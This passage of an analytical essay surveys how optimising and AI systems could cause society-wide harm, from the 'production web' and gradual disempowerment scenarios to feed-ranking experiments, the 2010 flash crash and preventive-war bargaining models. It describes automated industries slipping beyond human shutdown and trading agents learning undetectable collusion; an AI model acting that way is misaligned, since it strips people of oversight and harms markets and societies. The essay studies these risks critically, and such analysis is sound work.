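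Whether the loop grows depends on how strongly each system responds, and its speed determines whether anyone can step in. Two officials who exchanged letters once a week would take about a year to reach the fiftieth response, and one of them would surely phone the other before then. Controllers that respond every second would reach it in under a minute. Trading algorithms created a similar loop in the American stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, which people were able to reverse afterwards.

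Courts and protesters can't act within a minute, so they can only get limits put in place beforehand. One such limit is a cap on how much a controller may change its water draw within an hour. Another is an automatic pause that lasts until a person has checked the situation. Such limits would cause little trouble on a river, and the two owners would both want them. They are much harder to agree on when each side fears that a pause would let the other win, as opposing armed forces might.

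### Industries that need no human input

Critch and Russell's most ambitious story combines several of these mechanisms. It starts with software that helps managers make profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can do nearly all their work. Companies that automate more fully can make deals faster and sell more cheaply, and some companies that insist on keeping human workers go out of business. For years most people are better off, because goods are cheap and many of those who lose their jobs get generous severance pay.

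The automated companies increasingly prefer to trade with each other because they all work at the same speed. Eventually a group of them in materials, construction, utilities, freight and precision manufacturing can supply everything it needs. Critch and Russell call this group a "production web". Its companies pursue a vague mixture of profit, size, market share and status, which their software learned to pursue by imitating human executives. At first the web still sells to people, but it could keep operating if they stopped buying.

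Critch and Russell compare a closed loop of industries to an algal bloom. The algae take energy from the sun and materials from the sea, and need nothing from people. As a side effect, they sometimes produce toxins that harm swimmers and sea life. The industries could also harm people unintentionally, and would have no commercial reason to avoid it. In the story, they use up arable land, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen and damage the climate, until human survival is in doubt. Shortages of water and farmland are the most plausible of these harms, because industry already competes with people for both. Running out of oxygen is the least plausible, because the air holds enough to burn fuel at today's rate for many thousands of years.

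By the time people in the story agree that something is wrong, they depend on the web of automated companies for their basic needs. In the best ending, they shut it down and suffer decades of economic dislocation, and possibly famine. In the worst, they fight a war against the companies or die before they can organise one. Critch and Russell cite oil and tobacco as examples of industries that people built and then struggled to regulate.

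The story is a fictional illustration of how this harm could happen, and it gives no probability. Its weakest point is the step where the web of companies becomes able to run without people. Automating a company's management is far easier than automating every mine, repair crew and power line it relies on, and until all of those run without people, workers can stop the web by walking out. Governments can also refuse it the land, water rights and building permits it would need. In the story, auditors fail because the companies leave no records that a person can follow, so a law requiring such records early on might change the outcome. Critch and Russell also want an institution that regularly checks whether people could still shut down or redirect the automated economy.

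### Collapse by accumulation

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) defends the accumulative hypothesis, on which many relatively small disruptions caused by AI gradually weaken society's ability to absorb shocks, until one more event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Most writing on existential risk from AI is instead about a single disaster, in which a superintelligent system abruptly causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline. Kasirzadeh calls this the decisive hypothesis.

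She bases her argument on systems analysis, the study of how parts of a system affect each other. A local failure spreads through the connections between systems such as power grids and banks. The failures make each other worse, and past some threshold a small shock can have an enormous effect. She illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake media have destroyed trust, governments watch everyone, and the world economy has split into American and Chinese blocs. A cyberattack then blacks out parts of three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, governments are too busy at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

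The cyberattack in this scenario is deliberate, and so is much of the surveillance and disinformation that comes before it. So the scenario only partly supports the argument from side effects, by describing how unplanned damage to jobs and institutions could leave a society unable to withstand an attack it would otherwise survive.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more connected, as the rapid spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. This is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread widely, but it gives little reason to expect a permanent one, because the same connections also carried vaccines and financial aid during the pandemic.

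Whether disruptions accumulate depends on how fast people repair them. A society that loses 3 per cent of its capacity to cope each year and rebuilds 4 per cent is getting stronger, even if its losses look alarming. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, but she leaves open how anyone would tell when repair can no longer keep up. She proposes separate bodies to monitor each sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system.

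*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) found thirteen categories of society-wide risk in 86 academic papers. It recorded what the papers claimed without judging whether it was plausible, so its list doesn't establish that these harms could happen.

### Gradual disempowerment

A society could also lose its ability to repair the damage. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that the economy, culture and the state serve people reasonably well largely because they can't run without them. If AI gradually removed that need by replacing human participation, people would lose influence over all three, even if every AI system did what its owner asked. This would be a side effect because no company would intend it or consider it in its decisions.

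People have economic power as workers and customers. Kulveit and colleagues note that about 60 per cent of American GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Companies make coffee because people want it and have wages to buy it with. If AI does the work, people no longer get most of their money from wages, and companies have less reason to produce what people want. In the milder outcome, people live comfortably on investments or state payments but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In the extreme outcome, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and some people can't afford necessities.

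Culture has needed human minds to spread, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited the harm it could do. AI systems that write, recommend and read material could keep such an ideology going without human followers. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, raises a related worry that people who work with AI may outcompete people who work without it because they get more done, even if their work reflects their own values less well.

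States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that impoverishes its citizens shrinks its tax base. A state that lived off taxes on AI companies and used automated police would have less to fear from its people. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to "rentier states", which live on oil money and tend to depend less on their citizens. This is only a tendency. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one, although it also continued to need its citizens' work and taxes.

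Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one of these institutions to correct another moves the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, for example, citizens lose their economic power over the state and become dependent on it. If the government regulates culture to protect people from manipulation, it gains control over what they hear. Companies can also use their growing wealth to lobby against these measures, as tobacco companies lobbied against regulation for decades.

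Kulveit and colleagues still recommend taxes on AI revenue, mandatory human oversight of critical decisions and cultural norms against handing over too much to AI, but they expect these measures to be mostly stopgaps. Each one reduces the wealth that AI could produce, and the larger the reduction, the stronger the incentive to get round the measure. They say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process, though they believe people can still intervene.

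### Would people let it happen?

The philosopher Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues are unlikely because they describe societies that slide towards disaster without any serious opposition.

He accuses them of a form of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. Both accounts contain many feedback loops, but he thinks these all make matters worse, and that the accounts leave out the loops in which harm provokes a response that reduces it.

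He explains that such responses would come from what people believe about a technology, whatever its real effects. A sound bank will fail if enough depositors think it is failing and withdraw their money. Fear could likewise change the course of AI before the feared systems exist. Because experts and the public disagree so sharply, nobody can assume that people will accept AI calmly.

Beliefs can also lead people to organise. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers smashed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike for limits on the use of AI, some activists went on hunger strike, and others tried to poison the data that developers use to train AI. Many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than the Luddites were.

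Jedlička adds that countries will respond differently. The European Union has strict AI laws and a tradition of protecting workers, the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls companies and public debate, and the United States relies largely on voluntary measures. Early choices about rules and technical standards can also be hard to reverse, as they were with railway gauges. He therefore doubts that AI would spread the same way everywhere and disempower everyone. He also expects some people to grow attached to AI companions and defend them, and others to rebel against systems that seem to limit their freedom. He imagines politics dividing between "AI-loyalists" and "anti-AI radicals".

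From this he draws the idea of a social singularity. The technological singularity is a supposed threshold in AI development, such as an explosion in machine intelligence. A social singularity would be a sudden break in society, caused by people expecting that threshold, that changes how they develop, use or govern AI. It could happen first and prevent the technological singularity, which would make the prediction of that threshold self-defeating.

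The charge about feedback is partly unfair. The temporary recoveries in Kasirzadeh's scenario imply that something counteracts the damage, and the scenario includes protests and riots, although these only add to the chaos. Kulveit and colleagues write largely about the responses that Jedlička says they neglect. They argue that strikes, boycotts, votes and revolts, which people use to correct a society that is harming them, each lose force as AI replaces workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. Jedlička notes that they expect automated security forces to hold off a revolution, but he doesn't show that the forces would fail.

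His historical examples are better evidence that people resist than that their resistance succeeds. He concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, that today's protests are too small to halt the spread of AI, and that a government that crushes an uprising may end up stronger. He offers no probabilities, but he accepts that the gradual scenarios could unfold for a long time before unrest interrupted them, and that some paths could still end in disempowerment.

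Even so, he is right that a smooth and uniform decline is only one possibility, and Kulveit and colleagues don't do enough to show that it is the likely one. The disagreement is largely about timing. A strike works while the employer still needs the strikers, so resistance has its best chance before automation is complete. The screenwriters had that leverage, but workers whom a company has already replaced would have to rely on votes, courts or force.

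Differences between countries could lower the risk or raise it. They make it less likely that every society loses control at once, and they let one country learn from another's mistakes. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that a country that limits AI to protect its people may fall behind one that doesn't, so the strongest economies could be those whose citizens have the least influence. Governments would then face the same choice as the companies on the river, but no higher authority could impose a charge on them.

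Resistance might lead to a good law, as public concern about food did, but it might also lead to the violent conflict that Jedlička expects if governments ignore the people whom AI leaves worse off.

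## What have optimising systems already done to societies?

Social media companies use optimisers to choose which posts billions of people see, and financial firms use them to buy and sell. Both kinds have operated at the scale of whole countries for more than a decade. Neither has much in common with a superintelligence, but people have had years to study their side effects.

### How a feed picks its posts

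In April 2023, Twitter's ranking system predicted ten things a user might do with each tweet, such as replying to it, retweeting it or lingering on it for two minutes. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, by Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), describes this approach as typical of the industry. The posts people are most likely to engage with go to the top.

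This only just counts as planning in the sense defined at the start, because the system looks one step ahead. It does not predict what a year of angry posts will do to a reader or an election, but it could still affect both. Companies test new versions of a ranking on groups of users and keep the versions that bring people back, so they may end up with one that changes people over time without anyone having predicted this.

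Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 to find out what the platform's ranking selected. They collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each person, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They then asked each person about all of these tweets in random order.

The ranked tweets were 0.47 standard deviations angrier than the comparison tweets, enough to move an average tweet to about the 68th percentile for anger. (A standard deviation measures how much things normally vary.) The ranked tweets were also 0.24 standard deviations more hostile to the other political side, and they left readers feeling 0.17 standard deviations worse about that side. The users' choice of accounts can't explain these differences, because the comparison tweets all came from accounts the users had chosen.

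People rated the engagement-ranked tweets slightly higher overall, but wanted the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones. So engagement is a proxy objective that goes wrong mainly on politics. Replacing it with what people say they want is only a partial fix. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted the tweets by what people said they wanted, anger and hostility fell, but mostly because tweets from the other side had disappeared. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

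### What happened when researchers changed the feeds

Selecting angry posts harms a society only if the posts change people. Political scientists usually look for a change in affective polarisation, which is dislike of people in the other party. They often measure it with a "feeling thermometer" that runs from 0 degrees (cold) to 100 (warm).

Several teams have randomly assigned real users to different social media feeds. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues showed Facebook users fewer posts from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, 2023). Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid users of X, formerly Twitter, to stay on either the ranked feed or a chronological one (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues moved hostile political posts up or down people's feeds on X, in an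 experiment first reported in 2024 (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*) and published in *Science* in 2025. Stray, Baker and colleagues tested five gentler rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit at once (*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, 2026).

| Experiment | Period | Users | Effect on feelings about the other party |
|---|---|---|---|
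| Nyhan and colleagues | Three months, late 2020 | 23,377 | None measurable; the data rule out 0.12 standard deviations or more |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Seven weeks, summer 2023 | 4,965 | None significant |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Ten days, summer 2024 | 1,256 | 2.1 degrees warmer with less hostile content, 2.5 degrees colder with more |
| Stray and colleagues | Six months, from September 2024 | 9,386 | Gap between own party and other party 1.5 degrees narrower (polarisation index down 0.03 standard deviations) |

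The Facebook experiment was part of a joint project by Meta and outside academics around the 2020 American presidential election. Meta could not block the results. The share of posts from like-minded sources fell from 54 to 36 per cent, but none of eight measures of political attitudes changed detectably. A companion experiment gave Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. They spent much less time on the platforms, according to *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), a summary from IDDP, a research institute at George Washington University. They also saw more political and untrustworthy content, and Facebook users saw less uncivil content. Their political attitudes didn't detectably change either.

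Piccardi and colleagues were more selective about which posts to move. They used a language model to score political posts for eight attitudes, including support for partisan violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties, and moved only posts that expressed at least four. These made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw. After a week of seeing almost none of them, participants felt about 2 degrees warmer towards the other party, roughly as much as American feelings had cooled over three years. They also reported less anger while scrolling, but this had worn off by the final survey. The participants weren't typical, because the researchers had excluded anyone who saw hardly any politics on X.

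The six-month experiment suggests that the benefit of a gentler feed can last, but the effect was tiny. An improvement of 0.03 standard deviations would move an average person to about the 51st percentile. Nyhan and colleagues could not rule out an effect this small, so the two results conflict less than their headlines suggest. Stray and colleagues found no change in support for partisan violence, empathy for the other side or well-being.

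They also measured whether a gentler platform would lose users. Under the new rankings, people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in engagement. Platforms would therefore seem to lose little business by making changes this mild, although users in the six-month experiment reported slightly worse experiences.

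### A feed that changed opinions about a war

Gauthier and colleagues studied people who moved from a chronological feed to X's ranked feed and people who moved the opposite way. They found an effect on opinions but none on affective polarisation.

Turning the ranking on moved people 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative positions on an index of attitudes to policy and current events. It also made their attitudes to the war in Ukraine more favourable to the Kremlin by the same amount, and made them 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Turning the ranking off had no measurable effect.

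The explanation seems to be whom people follow. The ranking promoted conservative activists, and some users began to follow them. After the ranking was turned off, those users' chronological feeds still contained the activists' accounts. About three quarters of the users had been on the ranked feed before the experiment began, so the change may already have happened for them.

This is the closest any of these experiments comes to relations between states, because voters' views of a foreign war can affect what their government does about it. But the shift was small, and it came from about 1,200 people who had originally preferred a chronological feed and may differ from everyone else. It is also unclear whether the shift was a side effect, since a platform's owner can choose what to promote. However, an earlier study found that Twitter's feed already favoured right-wing content when the company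 introduced ranking in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought it.

### Why the true effect could be larger or smaller

An experiment that changes a few thousand people's feeds leaves the rest of the country unchanged, so it can miss effects that ranking has on everyone. Suppose ranked feeds have led politicians and newspapers to write angrier posts, which has made everyone 10 degrees colder towards the other party, and each person's own ranked feed adds 1 degree more. If researchers switch off ranking for 5,000 people, they will remove only the 1 degree, because those people and the comparison group will both still read the angrier posts. The researchers will correctly report that ranking a person's own feed has an effect of 1 degree, but they won't have measured the other 10.

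Milli and colleagues call these "general equilibrium" effects, a term from economics for what happens once everyone has adjusted. Nyhan and colleagues add that a three-month study can't show the effects of using Facebook for years. Meta also made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's normal feed during the 2020 experiments, so the researchers were comparing their versions with a feed that the company was already altering.

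Stray and colleagues expect their rankings to have a larger effect if a whole platform adopts them, because people who write posts would then have a reason to write differently. Their browser extension also worked only on desktop computers, not phones. Their expectation is reasonable, but nobody has tested it, and people can also adjust in ways that weaken the effect. When Nyhan and colleagues showed people fewer like-minded posts, people engaged more often with the ones they still saw. If every large platform adopted such rankings, some users might move to a smaller one to express their anger.

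Studies that only observe people can't easily show whether posts made them extreme, because people with extreme views seek out posts that agree with them. Researchers once suspected that YouTube's recommendations led viewers step by step towards extreme videos, but later studies found that viewers often reached those channels through subscriptions and links from other websites. Americans' dislike of the other party has been rising for decades, by about 0.6 degrees a year on a 100-degree survey scale, so ranked feeds can't have started it.

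Averages may also hide strong effects on a minority of users. In 2020, about a fifth of American Facebook users, nearly 50 million people, got more than three quarters of what they saw from like-minded sources. Nyhan and colleagues looked for larger effects in many subgroups, including people who saw a lot of like-minded posts, and found none.

Together, the experiments suggest that ranking by engagement shows people more hostile posts than they would get by default, and that hostile posts make people like their political opponents a little less. Political scientists disagree about how closely this dislike is linked to violence. All of the experiments took place in the United States, where people have many other sources of news, but the worst harm that anyone has attributed to a feed happened in a country where many people had hardly any other sources.

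### Myanmar

In August 2017, Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in the west of the country. More than 700,000 of them fled to Bangladesh. For years beforehand, politicians, nationalist monks and soldiers had used Facebook to describe the Rohingya as vermin and invaders. Mobile phones had only recently become cheap in Myanmar, and most people online used little besides Facebook.

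In 2018, a fact-finding mission appointed by the United Nations called for the prosecution of senior generals for crimes including genocide. It described Facebook as a useful instrument for people who wanted to spread hatred, and called the company's response slow and ineffective. The mission did not determine how much of the violence Facebook had caused, and asked for an independent and thorough investigation of that question.

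Amnesty International went further in 2022, concluding that Facebook's ranking had actively promoted hateful posts because they kept people engaged, and that Meta had contributed substantially to the atrocities. It based these findings on leaked company documents and interviews with Rohingya refugees. The harm Amnesty describes is a side effect in the sense used here, because the ranking's objective included clicks and comments but not the effects on the Rohingya.

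The mechanism is plausible, and the American audit of Twitter found the same kind of selection. But there is no measure of how many people saw a hateful post because of the ranking, or of how many acted differently as a result. Some of the material also spread without ranking. In September 2017, for example, people used Facebook's Messenger to privately forward chain messages warning Buddhists and Muslims that the other group was about to attack.

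Weak moderation also mattered, and it would have been a problem even with a chronological feed. Reuters reported that in early 2015 Facebook had only two reviewers who could read Burmese. The company admitted in 2018 that it had not done enough to stop people using the platform to incite violence.

Myanmar's army had its own reasons for expelling the Rohingya, and had done so before without any help from social media. It drove about 200,000 of them into Bangladesh in 1978 and about 250,000 more in 1991 and 1992. Ranking may have made the 2017 campaign more popular, or made neighbours readier to join in, but the army would probably have carried it out anyway.

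Refugees sued Meta in California in 2021 for $150 billion. A federal judge dismissed the case without ruling on whether the ranking had caused any of the violence, so the lawsuit did not produce the investigation the UN mission wanted.

Myanmar also shows how correction can fail, because the state that would usually regulate a harmful company was carrying out the violence. Even governments that want to act can struggle to do so. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen give the example of Australia, which proposed in 2021 to make platforms pay for news. Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country before the two sides reached an agreement.

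### Twenty minutes in May 2010

The most famous damage from automated trading, the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, happened much faster, and investigators could reconstruct it almost second by second. The two main American market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published their joint account that September.

Share prices had been falling all day because of worries about Greek debt. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The program was set to sell at a rate equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

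This rule uses volume as a proxy for the number of willing buyers. On most days that works, because a busy market can absorb a large sale. But suppose 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, and in the next minute a few fast trading firms pass the same contracts back and forth until the count reaches 50,000. The program goes from selling 900 contracts a minute to 4,500, even though there are no more real buyers than before.

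Something like this happened. The events went as follows:

- **2:32 to 2:41.** High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts.
- **2:41 to 2:44.** They began to sell what they had bought, and the price fell by about 3 per cent. Volume rose, so the fund's program sold faster.
- **2:45:13 to 2:45:27.** High-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds, about half of all trading, while adding only about 200 to their own holdings. The price had now fallen by more than 5 per cent in under five minutes.
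- **2:45:28.** An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose.

The trouble had already spread to individual shares. Many firms' systems had paused automatically when prices moved sharply, which left few buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of moments earlier. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. By about 3 o'clock most prices had returned to sensible levels, and the exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

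The fund's program did no more planning than a thermostat does. Many of the systems it traded with were more sophisticated, and each acted reasonably to protect its owner from losses, but their combined effect with the fund's program was a collapse. Better planning by the fund would probably have helped. A program that considered price would have slowed down, and an earlier sale of similar size had taken more than five hours.

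Deliberate misconduct may have been partly to blame. In 2015, American prosecutors accused Navinder Sarao, a London trader, of contributing to the fall by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the following year. Economists still disagree about how much his orders and the fund's sale each contributed.

### What circuit breakers changed

Regulators responded within weeks. From June 2010, they required exchanges to pause trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes. In 2013 a more refined system began to replace this rule. It sets a band around each share's recent average price, blocks trades outside the band, and pauses trading if the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds.

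These pauses have side effects too. Turbulent trading on the morning of 24 August 2015 set off nearly 1,300 of them. Many were in funds that hold baskets of shares, and traders found it hard to value a fund when they couldn't trade it or some of the shares inside it. Still, the American market as a whole has not had another flash crash on the scale of the one in 2010. In March 2020, when the pandemic caused much larger falls, the market-wide pause took effect four times and worked as designed.

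Markets are unusually easy to protect in this way because a few exchanges handle the trades, one country's regulators have authority over them, everyone can agree on what a price is, and trades can be cancelled. None of this is true of a feed. No instrument would show a 10 per cent rise in hatred over five minutes, and nobody can undo a feed's effect on what its readers believe.

### AI agents in markets

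The trading programs of 2010 followed rules that people had written, while newer ones learn their strategies. Hammond and colleagues report that groups of advanced AI agents already trade assets worth millions of dollars, though such groups are still fairly rare. They warn that an error that would be acceptable in one agent can compound across a network of them. They want developers of other systems to learn from how regulators handle financial markets.

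They also warn that agents meant to compete may learn to collude, a danger that circuit breakers don't address. The economists Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji tested this by letting trading programs learn by trial and error in a simulated market. The programs came to trade less aggressively against each other and made higher profits than competition would have allowed, and prices became less informative. Nobody had told the programs to cooperate and they had no means of communicating, so a regulator looking for an illegal agreement would find none.

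Agents built on language models may have a different weakness. In markets simulated by Alejandro Lopez-Lira, another economist, the agents kept to the strategies in their instructions whether or not these made money. This makes them predictable but not necessarily safe, since the fund's program in 2010 also followed its instructions. Lopez-Lira points out that many agents using similar models could also react to the same news in the same way. So far this evidence comes from simulations, which leave out most of the people and safeguards in a real market.

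### How far along the chain these cases go

Both kinds of optimiser have caused side effects, so real examples support the first link of the argument. The evidence for the second link is weaker. The flash crash disrupted a national market, but for less than an hour. Feeds have reached whole societies, but their measured effects are small, and the one case of mass violence had powerful human causes.

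No known case has led to a war between states. When Myanmar expelled the Rohingya, Bangladesh suddenly had to shelter more than 700,000 people, but it responded with diplomacy and appeals for aid. Companies are also unlikely to start such a war. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen think an AI arms race between a state and a company is possible but unlikely to lead directly to armed conflict.

This record is only mildly reassuring about war between great powers, because such wars are rare anyway. If feeds and trading programs had added 0.1 percentage points to the chance of one every year, there would still be a more than 98 per cent chance of fifteen years passing without an extra war. The record also covers only systems that could show people posts or trade shares, none of which could change which country was likely to win a war.

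## When would an AI-driven shift in power lead to war?

Unlike feeds and trading programs, AI systems that run factories or do scientific research might shift military power between countries, even if the companies that own them only want to make money. If one country's companies start using such systems a few years before another's, the first country could gain a large economic and military lead. This shift would be a side effect, because the systems' objectives would include profit but not the alarm that the growth caused abroad. The rival might then start a preventive war, which means fighting now because it expects to be weaker later.

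### Why states ever fight

Expecting to be weaker is not by itself a reason to fight. Both sides lose lives and money in a war, so both would do better to agree on a settlement beforehand. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, treats the failure to reach such a settlement as the central puzzle about war.

In his example, two states dispute $100. Either can go to war, which costs each state $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each state (half of $100, minus $20), so both would prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

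In general, call the whole prize 1 and let p be the chance that state A would beat state B. A wants at least p minus its cost of war. B wants at least (1 − p) minus its own cost, so it will let A have anything up to p plus that cost. The settlements that both prefer to fighting form the bargaining range:

p − (A's cost) to p + (B's cost)

In the $100 example, the range runs from 0.3 to 0.7. Such a range exists whenever both sides lose something by fighting, the prize can be divided, and leaders don't prefer gambling for the whole prize to getting half for certain. So two governments that share a drying river should be able to find a treaty that both prefer to war. If they fight anyway, something must have kept them from agreeing on one.

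One possible obstacle is private information. Leaders know more about their own forces than their rivals do, and they have reasons to bluff or to hide what they know. If both states in the example were sure of winning, each would demand $80, and no split of $100 could satisfy both. Fearon's historical case is the Russo-Japanese War, which began in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they could win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan knew a lot about Russian weaknesses but couldn't use this knowledge to win concessions, because the Russians would not have believed a boast, and explaining the Japanese plan in detail would have helped them defeat it.

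Another obstacle to a peaceful deal is a prize that nobody can divide, as when two princes claim one throne. Fearon finds this explanation for war less convincing, because states can usually add money or concessions on other issues. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, for example. When such deals are impossible, domestic politics is often the reason.

Fearon's remaining explanation is a commitment problem, in which a state can't credibly promise not to exploit its future strength. Of the three, it matters most for a technology that could quickly change the balance of power.

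### A promise that nobody can enforce

Fearon extends his model to states whose strength changes over time. As an invented example, suppose that A and B dispute a prize worth 1 a year. Both value each year's prize at 0.9 times the previous year's, so owning it forever is worth 10. A war does one-time damage worth 0.1 to each side, and the winner keeps the prize for good. A has a 0.5 chance of winning a war today, but B is growing stronger, and by next year A's chance will be only 0.1. From then on, B proposes how to divide the prize, and it offers A just enough to keep A from fighting.

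If A fights now, it can expect

0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9

If A waits, a war next year will be worth only 0.1 × 10 − 0.1 = 0.9 to it, so B will offer it no more than that. The most B can do today is to hand over the whole of this year's prize, which gives A

1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.81

So A fights, although both states would do better by splitting the prize evenly every year, which would give each 5 instead of the 4.9 each gets from war. But next year B could cut A's share from a half to 9 per cent, and A would still do no better by fighting. B would promise today not to do this, but no court could enforce the promise. Fearon argues that B's growth leads to war only because B can't commit itself in this way.

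A smaller shift need not cause war. If A's chance will fall only to 0.45, A can get up to 1 + 0.9 × 4.4 = 4.96 from peace, which is more than the 4.9 it expects from war. The break-even point is about 0.44, so with losses from war this small, a drop of six percentage points in one year is enough to cause a war. The speed of the shift matters more than its total size. If A's chance fell from 0.5 to 0.1 at four points a year for ten years, B could keep the peace by offering A 85 per cent of the prize in the first year and a little less each year while the shift lasted.

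The cost of war matters too:

| A's chance next year | Cost of war to each side | Value to A of fighting now | Most that peace can give A | A's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 1.81 | Fight |
| 0.45 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 4.96 | Peace |
| 0.1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Fight |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0 | 1 | Peace |

Preventive motives for war have been common historically. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's judgement that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, though none of those powers had nuclear weapons.

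### What nuclear weapons change

In this example, if war would do A more than 4 worth of damage, A prefers peace even if its chance of winning will fall to 0.1 or to zero. Fighting would leave A with less than 1, and B can offer it 1 by handing over this year's prize. Damage of 4 is 40 per cent of everything at stake. In almost any dispute between states, a nuclear war would do more damage than that, so a nuclear-armed country would have no good reason to attack a nuclear-armed rival that is overtaking it.

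This is less reassuring because Fearon measures the cost of war relative to the value of winning. The same war therefore has a lower cost in his model when leaders care more about what they would lose. If they believe that a rival's lead would end their state's independence, even a terrible war may look acceptable. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red", which expressed that attitude.

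Leaders also usually consider limited steps that might lead to nuclear war, and rarely choose between peace and certain nuclear war. Suppose a nuclear war would cost 30, three times the value of the whole prize, and an attack on the rival's computing centres has a 10 per cent chance of starting one. The expected cost of the attack is 3, which is below 4. If the attack, like the war in the example, has an even chance of success, A is back in the third row of the table and attacks.

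States have nevertheless passed up good opportunities for preventive war. In the late 1940s, the United States had the only atomic bombs and expected to lose that monopoly. Some people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, wanted to threaten the Soviet Union before that happened, but the American government never attacked.

### Growth as a by-product

AI could shift power just by making one country's economy grow faster. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that capable AI agents would turn capital into labour, since a country could add workers by installing more chips. In a 2023 survey of AI experts, more than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports this figure and argues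 that a race between the United States and China could lead to war.

Economic growth at familiar speeds is unlikely to shift power fast enough to lead to war. If two equal economies grow at 8 and 3 per cent a year, the faster one is 27 per cent larger after five years. China's economy grew by roughly 10 per cent a year for three decades, and no great power attacked it. But at 30 and 3 per cent, the faster economy would be more than three times as large after five years. Even then, sceptics cited by Rendall and colleagues point out that new ideas must still go through procurement and production before they have any effect, which gives a rival time to adjust. Growth could also ease tension by making resources less scarce.

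A sudden advance in research is more dangerous, because it might change the likely result of a war within months. It could also come from a company with no military aims. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper about how the United States could reassure its rivals, cites research on how Chinese military writers reacted to AlphaGo, a program that played the board game Go. The writers treated it as evidence of American state power, although a commercial laboratory owned by Google built it. A company that releases a much better research system could therefore alarm a foreign army without meaning to.

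### Strength that nobody can count

AI capabilities are harder to observe than missile silos, which satellites can count. Rendall and colleagues note that even the available tests of AI systems are imprecise and often wrong, so two governments could easily reach different conclusions about who is ahead. One of them might also enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems. Both could then expect to win, as in Fearon's case of private information.

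Openness would only partly help, because a government that proved it could black out its rival's power grid would also show the rival which weaknesses to repair. Japan had the same problem before its war with Russia in 1904. Leaders may also reach conflicting estimates simply because the technology is hard to understand. Fearon considers this entirely plausible, though he wouldn't count it as a disagreement between fully rational states.

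### Submarines, missiles and a decisive lead

The greatest fear is that a lead in AI could become large enough to end nuclear deterrence. Nuclear powers hide some of their missiles on submarines and mobile launchers so that no surprise attack can destroy them all. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that advanced AI might reveal where the submarines or launchers are. It might also design a missile defence that stops the missiles that survive an attack. The attacker's expected cost of war would then fall from far above 4 to a level it might accept.

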